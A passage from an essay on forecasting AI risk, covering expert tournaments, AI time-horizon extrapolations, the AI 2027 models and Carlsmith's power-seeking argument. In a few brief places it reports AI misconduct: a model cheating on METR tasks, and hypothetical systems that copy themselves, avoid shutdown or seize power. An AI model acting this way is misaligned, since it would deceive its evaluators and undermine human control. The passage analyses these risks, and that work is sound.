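| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement was about how dangerous the world is in general.

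The two groups agreed more on what to do. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest why four months of discussion had so little effect. People who weigh evidence as probability theory prescribes should move closer together as they share it, but people who mostly look for support for their existing beliefs may not, especially when the outcome is too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

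This evidence concerns only the worried side. The superforecasters did not move much either, and they were less accurate than the experts on the near-term AI questions that have since resolved, so they also had something to learn.

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. When the median is low, anyone with a high estimate who assumes that others roughly agree will overestimate it, whether or not the high estimate is right. So the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that good judges consider the risks small.

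Several participants blamed the format. One superforecaster wrote that the discussion had run out of new arguments within a couple of weeks but dragged on for nearly three months, and that 59 questions left too little time for the few that mattered. By the time experts and superforecasters met, they had been working for months, and the organisers no longer required them to post. Others complained about text-only debate with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and about waiting more than a week for replies. One estimated that only a third of the group joined the discussion. An expert in biology could not persuade the superforecasters that engineered pathogens were a serious threat, partly because the rules on hazardous information kept the best evidence out of the debate.

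Recruitment and dropout also raised doubts. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

These complaints come from a few people's recollections, but all agree that the tournament gave the two sides little sustained contact. The two sides' failure to converge is therefore weak evidence that discussion cannot work.

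### Eight weeks between two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a second experiment in April and May 2023 that dealt with most of the complaints. It recruited eleven people sceptical about AI risk and eleven concerned about it, and had them work only on that subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the method adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks both groups read, forecast, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

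Both camps estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned camp's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical camp's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The higher median was still about 170 times the lower one.

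The debate caused little of even the small change in estimates. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why the estimates moved so little.

The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so the medians of 20% and 0.12% are not typical of experts and superforecasters. The midpoint is about 10%, but that figure depends on the decision to recruit eleven people from each side. When discussion doesn't change either group's views, the average depends largely on who was picked for the panel.

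### The search for questions that would change minds

The 22 participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. Most of these questions were due to be answered by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was yes and if it was no.

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good crux. A concerned participant puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a yes on the crux question at 20%. A yes would lower the risk estimate to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, these average 25%, as they must if the participant is consistent. Under the logarithmic rule, the participant expects a score of 0.562 now and 0.533 once the answer is known. Somebody who knew whether the catastrophe would happen would score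 zero. The crux therefore improves the expected score by 0.029, about 5% of the improvement from perfect knowledge. In the matching example for a sceptic, who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, the figure is about 9%. At least half of each camp had a crux of roughly this quality.

Narrowing the gap between the camps was harder. One of the best questions for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

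Part of the reason is arithmetical. Suppose that a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% agree that some event has an even chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, they will move to 35% and 1.8%, and if it doesn't, to 15% and 0.2%. The gap between them will be either 33.2 or 14.8 points, which averages 24, the same as today. People can expect an answer to bring them closer together only if they disagree about how likely it is, so that one of them will be surprised. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term developments in AI, so most short-term questions could not settle their dispute.

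The two camps also needed different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about whether researchers would learn to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals (alignment). The sceptics wanted to see lethal technologies or an AI system harmfully seeking power, and multi-step theoretical arguments rarely persuaded them.

The remaining disagreement was largely about timing and how the world works. Both camps expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance of a wider set of bad outcomes, which included extinction,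 a halving of the population and very low well-being. Some of this agreement comes from the wider definition rather than from timing.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. No forecasting question that resolves by 2030 directly tests either starting point.

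### Better questions from interviews

The same institute tested whether careful interviews could produce better cruxes. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100, and then for events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. One event could lead to another, forming a tree. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their view.

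For comparison, the researchers took the ten AI questions with the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions that the difference could have been chance. The table gives some of the highest scores, as a percentage of the information gained by learning whether extinction will happen.

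| Question | Where it came from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement or internet access, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Researchers succeed in aligning AI far more capable than people | Platforms | 0.28% |
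| A computer passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

The ratio of nine is large partly because the popular questions had little bearing on extinction. Even good interview questions mostly provide a percent or two of what perfect knowledge would. The best question is informative because it describes a smaller version of the disaster, so a yes answer would come late.

The scores also depend on how eight people, most of them working quickly, expected to react. We will learn whether they do react that way only as the questions resolve. The raters were fairly sceptical about AI risk, and the ranking shows what would change the views of people like them. The experts tended to value questions about alignment more.

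### How discussion can make errors more alike

Election pollsters made the same mistakes without needing to talk to one another, because they used similar methods. Members of a panel that talks may also end up making the same mistakes, and the formula for averaging polls shows why that matters.

Discussion can make each expert more accurate but their average less accurate. If five experts are each typically off by 10 points, and the correlation between any two of their errors is 0.2, their average is typically off by the square root of 100 × (0.2 + 0.8/5), or 6 points. A discussion might reduce each expert's typical error to 8 points but also lead them all to adopt the same main assumption, raising the correlation to 0.8. Their average would then be off by the square root of 64 × (0.8 + 0.2/5), or 7.3 points. The typical distance between an expert and the panel's centre would fall from about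 9 points to under 4, so the panel would look much more certain than before. If the correlation rose only to 0.4, the average would improve slightly, to an error of 5.8 points.

There is evidence that discussion can help. Tetlock's group took part in geopolitical forecasting tournaments run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, between 2011 and 2015, and found that teamwork was one of four methods that beat a plain average of individual forecasts. Unlike forecasters of AI catastrophe, the forecasters in these tournaments soon learned whether they had been right.

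The 2022 tournament may also have made some errors more alike. Four of the seven earlier estimates listed in its briefing on AI risk were 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others saw the 10% estimate in the materials as the highest respectable answer and did not want to exceed it. Another recalled that about an eighth of the group had copied the structure of one published risk model and put in their own numbers. These are impressions, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% shows that many people ignored the examples. But later debate would not have made the estimates based on the same model independent.

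### The newest panels, human and artificial

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT and Queensland study of 272 experts, is the largest recent elicitation. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each kind of risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Before the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them.

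After three rounds, the experts' estimates of the expected harm clustered around the middle level, but they still disagreed sharply about how many points to give to catastrophe. Similarly, the 2016 election forecasters shared a best guess but differed over how wrong it could be. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them. The survey design may have helped the disagreement persist, since the software filled in each person's earlier answers and keeping them took no effort.

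The study's catastrophe estimates are much higher than the tournament's, partly because its threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is much lower. The experts gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing that much harm within five years if governments and companies added no new safeguards.

Because expert panels are slow and expensive, some researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used a panel consisting only of models to estimate how much doubt remains in a developer's argument that its system is safe. They value the method because others can rerun it and read all the reasoning. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends that simulated experts follow a structured process like the one for human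 experts.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested such panels more fully. They gave five copies of a model different characters, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and had another copy act as mediator. In one test, the panels predicted how often an AI agent would succeed at hacking tasks, without seeing that agent's result. The predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 points on average. In another test, GPT-5.1's estimates of the risk from AI-assisted malware differed from those of one human panel by 5 points on average. That panel's estimates differed from those of a second human panel by 16.6 points.

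Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the study of nine cybersecurity experts and measured how feedback changed disagreement. In the first round, characters running on the same model differed by 2.4 points per question, and the same character running on two different models differed by 4.8. Feedback cut the gap between characters to 0.5 points, but the gap between models only to 4.4, so agreement within one model's panel was weak evidence that the panel was right. The spread among human panellists also fell, by about a quarter, compared with about 60% for Claude Opus 4.1.

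On one question, most of the characters in both panels made the same error. The briefing said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. The characters had to estimate how much paying victims would hand over once criminals had AI. In each panel, four of the five instead started from $165,000, the average over all victims (30% of $550,000), and both panels ended up with estimates below $550,000, the briefing's figure for attacks without AI. The feedback round did not correct this. The researchers found the error by reading the written reasoning, and when they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

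Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread in the first round and the disagreement between different models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread at the end. The same caution applies to human panels, because their answers also converged after feedback. Anyone combining estimates from an elicitation needs the answers people gave before seeing anyone else's, because the final answers can make the panel look more certain than its evidence allows.

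## How the shape of a curve moves an AI timeline

LEAP's experts thought an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress, so an estimate of AI risk depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress. Many forecasters make that forecast by extending a trend instead of asking a panel. The trend they use most is the *time horizon* measured by the testing organisation METR. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Forecasters who accept the same measurements can still reach dates decades apart, because they extend them with curves of different shapes.

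### From a task length to a date

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) measured time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by timing people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and comparing those times with AI models' results on the same tasks. Models mostly succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so a curve fitted to the results gives a model's time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes a stricter 80% horizon, which is shorter. A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about an hour, and the model may finish them much faster.

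To turn this into a date, a forecaster needs today's horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon at which AI could do the job in question. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Ten more doublings would bring the horizon to 1,024 weeks, or about twenty working years.

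Suppose that a doubling takes four months. If that never changes, ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, they take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24 and so on, and the total for n doublings is

4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

For ten doublings this is 26 months. The table also shows what happens if each doubling is 10% slower than the last.

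| Doublings needed | Months at a constant pace | Months if each is 10% quicker | Months if each is 10% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 64 |
| 20 | 80 | 35 | 229 |
| 30 | 120 | 38 | 658 |

The first row shows why a year of data hardly helps to choose between the curves. By the last row, the curves are more than fifty years apart. The choice of curve matters more the further away the target is, much as the assumption about polling error in 2016 mattered more the closer a forecast came to certainty.

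The quicker curve can never pass 40 months, because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the horizon becomes infinite. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace programmers, and it may be that no finite one is enough, not even the 20 million or so working years that thirty doublings from a working week would give. The quicker curve reaches an infinite horizon in just over three years, which growth at a constant pace never does.

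### The AI 2027 models and their critic

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 was faster than its writers' own best guesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the lead forecasters, had already moved his median date from 2027 to 2028, and suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

The scenario came with a timelines model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters put about 40% of their probability on a constant doubling time and about 40% on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

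The second curve reaches infinity after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, around the start of 2029, whatever its starting horizon. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

This curve also hid a large disagreement about the target. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten working years, and Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half was enough. At a constant pace, Jurkovic's target is 45 months away and Lifland's is 73, a gap of more than two years. On the quicker curve they are 29 and 37 months away, a gap of eight months.

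In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a critique of the model. titotal objected that even the "exponential" curve was not exponential, because the forecasters added a speed-up from AI's help with research to every curve. Projected backwards, that speed-up implied that AI research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had put AI's contribution at 3% to 30%. For the more elaborate version, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on a benchmark of research tasks in their write-up, but their simulation used dates they had chosen by hand.

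The most serious criticism concerned the shape of the curve. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points, and they matched the past equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each with an argument for which measurements to trust, and their predictions for the arrival of superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never. More careful work on any one curve could not have removed this structural uncertainty.

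Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes but kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and asked what better model people should use. They replied more fully that December in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, where they disagreed with most of the criticisms. They argued that "the alternative to modeling is vibes" and that using both was better than vibes alone. But with Lifland's settings, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

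Both sides had a point. Titotal offered no alternative forecast, and a decision-maker who rejects every model still has to assume some date. But the model's median moved by 27 months when its builders repaired it, with no new facts about AI, so its uncertainty was far greater than its published range suggested. The forecasters also had another warning, since FutureSearch (2025), which helped produce the original forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

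### What newer measurements can settle

The two curves can now be compared with a year of data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, 3.6 doublings more. At the forecasters' starting pace, those doublings should have taken 16 months on the constant curve and 14 on the quicker one. They took a little over 13. This slightly favours the quicker curve, but a constant doubling time of 3.7 months would fit just as well.

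Time horizons grew threefold a year before 2024 and have recently grown tenfold a year, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, so the doubling time fell from about 7.6 months to 3.6. The post attributes the change to developers spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. On this account, growth sped up once, and the doubling time will not keep shrinking.

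Even forecasters who stuck to a simple trend had to decide which years to count. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast for the end of 2026. The long-run pace implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, but the forecaster raised the median to 24 hours because recent progress had been faster, and put the 80th percentile at around 40 hours. The best models had reached that upper figure, about one working week, by November.

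The level of the time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months on the current trend. That is small compared with the effect of an error in the curve's shape, which can move the date of a distant target by decades.

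The level can be much harder to pin down for a single model. In June 2026, METR's testers found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if the testers counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if they excluded them, and over 270 hours if they counted them as successes. The highest and lowest figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress, and METR considered none of the three robust.

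Long tasks were the weak point, because METR had few of them. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

A deeper problem is that the scale itself may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Successive models passing through that range would show a burst of faster-than-exponential growth in time horizon, even if their underlying ability were rising at a steady rate.

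Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI ability has no proper scale at all. Each extra degree on a thermometer is the same amount of extra heat, but an extra hour of time horizon has no fixed value in ability. Whether progress is exponential then depends on the unit. A horizon that doubles every four months is a curve when plotted in hours and a straight line when plotted in doublings. Forecasters can still estimate when the horizon will reach a given length, but Lewis's argument weakens any claim that ability must follow a particular curve because the horizon has.

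METR's latest update adds longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR, and METR staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, a trend measured on tasks with checkable answers could reach its target well before AI can replace researchers.

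### The rebuilt model and its revisions

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its model with one that forecasts the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One of the new model's 33 parameters sets whether the time horizon doubles faster over time. Thomas Kwa found in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing this parameter alone could move the automated coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

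Kwa thought that nobody could measure this parameter well enough, so he built a model with 8 parameters and no time horizon. He instead used effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. In his model, the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching but never reaching 100%.

The middle of Kwa's ranges gives a rough version of the result. The share of research that AI can do starts at 37.5%, which is odds of 0.6, and has to reach 99%, which is odds of 99, or 165 times higher. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 takes about 17 times more effective compute, and reaching 99% takes 5.1 of these multiplications. If effective compute keeps growing at Kwa's initial rate of 13-fold a year, this takes 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. His full simulations, in which computing growth later slows and automation speeds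 up research, had a median of 2032. He spent about 15 hours on the model and put little weight on the exact year, but he thought any reasonable model would have superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036 unless progress stalled or people slowed it deliberately.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", and they added two other methods. One extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, their favourite, extrapolated uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

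Kokotajlo's median was that programmers already worked twice as fast with AI (an uplift of 2), that the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and ends in mid-2028. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the rise would take 18 months. The shape of the curve moves the date by only three months because the target is close. The starting value matters much more. If the uplift started at 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, steady 5-month doublings would take 44 months and end in 2030.

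Three months later the team moved its dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. If nobody substantially slows development, the forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

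| Forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI 2027 time-horizon model, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| December 2025 | The same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo, using the rebuilt model | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| February 2026 | Kwa | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
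| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the AI Futures forecasters | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's later date in August does not mean that the forecast had slipped, because a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder. The forecasters said that month that their timelines had become slightly shorter. The April change, announced in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), came partly from an ordinary parameter, the horizon's doubling time, which the forecasters had cut from an estimated 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

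The forecast dates first moved more than two years later, then moved earlier by about as much. Over the same period, the project's estimate of real progress changed little, from about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027* in February to 70% to 90% by August. The AI industry stayed fairly close to a steady trend, and most of the movement in the forecasters' dates came from the models they used to extend that trend.

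### Dates from a panel

LEAP's panel members may use any method they like, and they expect much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their estimates, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, of when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

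The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date applies only if the event happens this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

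The experts' answers in the same survey imply that growth in the 80% horizon will slow sharply after 2026. When the survey began, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is 1.2 doublings in about eight months, and gave a 50% chance of 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours is another 1.2 doublings, which the experts expected to take three years or more.

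Mythos Preview's result of 3 hours and 6 minutes came out three days before the survey closed, so the model had nearly reached the experts' year-end figure with over seven months left in the year. At four months per doubling, the horizon would pass 8 hours in 2026. Superforecasters expected it to do so in 2028, and members of the public in 2037.

Part of the gap between the panel and the AI Futures forecasters comes from different definitions rather than disagreement about the curve. The AI Futures forecasters assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, while the panel's dates include any delay from regulation, cost or accident. The panel also counts the machine as existing only once a majority of its members agree that it does. Still, the November forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and different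 definitions can't account for most of a gap of over twenty years.

### What the models share

When the August methods gave similar dates, Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently" and became somewhat more confident. The methods did use different evidence, and if one had given 2040, that would have been a reason to worry. But their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasts would have been.

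The same three people chose the settings for every method. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing uplift settings for the full one. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland's judgement when estimating the uplift doubling time. The methods also fed into one larger model, with the same assumptions about computing growth and how much AI would speed up research. If the errors of each pair of methods have a correlation of 0.7, the formula for averaging polls makes three such methods worth about 1.25 independent ones.

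METR's November estimate was a partial test of the three methods. If it was right, all three had predicted progress that was too slow, and combining them did not correct the error. The 2016 state polls had likewise agreed with one another and erred in the same direction.

The November forecast has the same weakness. The dates its methods give for a superhuman AI researcher run from February 2027 to mid-2028, a narrow range for such a contested question. One method extrapolates research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and others extrapolate from staff reports of their own productivity or from Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI was doing. The earliest date comes from keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate, so it cannot be used to check that estimate. Much of the evidence concerns one company, and the forecasters named METR's report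 as the largest single influence on them. If the true acceleration was 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, instead of 2, most of the dates would move later together.

Kwa's model is a better check because it uses neither the time horizon nor the accelerating curve. It still points to the early 2030s, which suggests that a fairly early date does not depend entirely on the most disputed assumption. But Kwa built it by simplifying the AI Futures model and took its settings partly from other timeline models and from asking people, so it may share their mistakes.

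LEAP's members are more independent, though probably not entirely, since they follow the same news. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer calling METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. If that graph is misleading, people who learned to think about AI progress from it will tend to make the same errors.

Two of the forecasters tried to allow for faults they could not identify. For the original *AI 2027* model, Lifland had moved the median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and he concluded in August that the later date looked more accurate. Brendan Halstead thought the August model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Both adjustments moved the forecasts later, but METR's report then showed faster progress than expected.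 Just as a polling error in 2016 could have helped either candidate, a mistake in the shape of a curve can make a date too early or too late, so allowing for it means giving more probability to both early and late dates.

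## Risk models that multiply steps, and what happens when the steps are linked

Some forecasters estimate the chance that powerful AI, once it exists, causes a catastrophe by listing the steps that would all have to happen. They give each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Readers can then see which step they disagree about. But the steps may share a cause, as the results in Michigan and Wisconsin did in 2016, and a forecaster who overlooks the link can get an answer far too low.

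### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that by 2070 people will lose control of AI systems that then permanently take power from humanity. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans that take account of what power over people would make possible.

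| Premise | Probability if the premises above it are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
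| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

For any three events, the probability that A, B and C all happen is exactly P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). When a risk model multiplies conditional probabilities in this way, any error must come from the numbers or from the assumption that a catastrophe needs every step.

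Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He put the third premise at just 40% because a system needs to be safe only in the situations it actually meets, and because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems first. For the fifth premise, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, very far from the end of human control.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not publish new numbers for the steps. Small changes would be enough. If every 65% in the table becomes 74%, the 80% becomes 91% and every 40% becomes 46%, the product is 10%. Someone who is slightly too optimistic about every step can therefore end up with an estimate half as large as it should be. Carlsmith also reported that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

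A reader who disagrees with one premise can change its probability in the table and recompute the product. For example, someone sure that such systems will exist well before 2070 can replace the first 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. But that person should probably change the probability of the third premise as well, because part of Carlsmith's hope was that researchers would have up to fifty years to work on safety, and they would have less time if the systems arrived early.

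### Two possible worlds

Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each step is 90% likely if AI is hard to control and 10% likely if it is easy to control.

Each of the three steps has an average probability of 50%, and multiplying those averages gives a 12.5% chance of catastrophe. But the chance is 0.9³, or 72.9%, in the hard world and 0.1³, or 0.1%, in the easy one. The correct estimate is the average of those two, 36.5%, which is almost three times as high as 12.5%.

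Multiplying conditional probabilities also gives 36.5% if the forecaster estimates them correctly. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the hard world becomes 90% likely, so the second step has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After two steps the hard world is almost 99% likely, and the third step has an 89% chance. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives 36.5%. The forecaster who got 12.5% used today's 50% estimate for every step, without updating it on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

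The gap widens as the chain gets longer. With six such steps, multiplying the averages gives 1 in 64, while the true chance is more than 1 in 4.

Links between steps can also make the multiplied estimate too high. This happens when conditions that make one step more likely make the next less likely. If the chances of two steps are equally likely to be 90% and 10% or 10% and 90%, each step averages 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 25%, but the true chance that both steps happen is 9%. Something like this could happen between Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, since an accident that costs a trillion dollars might frighten governments into acting.

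Carlsmith tested his model by using low values for every premise and then high ones, which gave risks of about 1% and about 40%. If a reader treats these as two possible worlds and gives the worse one a 25% chance, the overall risk is about 11%. Drawing each premise's value separately makes a result near 40% rare, because all the values have to come up high. Carlsmith noted that this kind of sampling narrowed his range and missed some of the correlations between premises.

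### Silver's six hurdles

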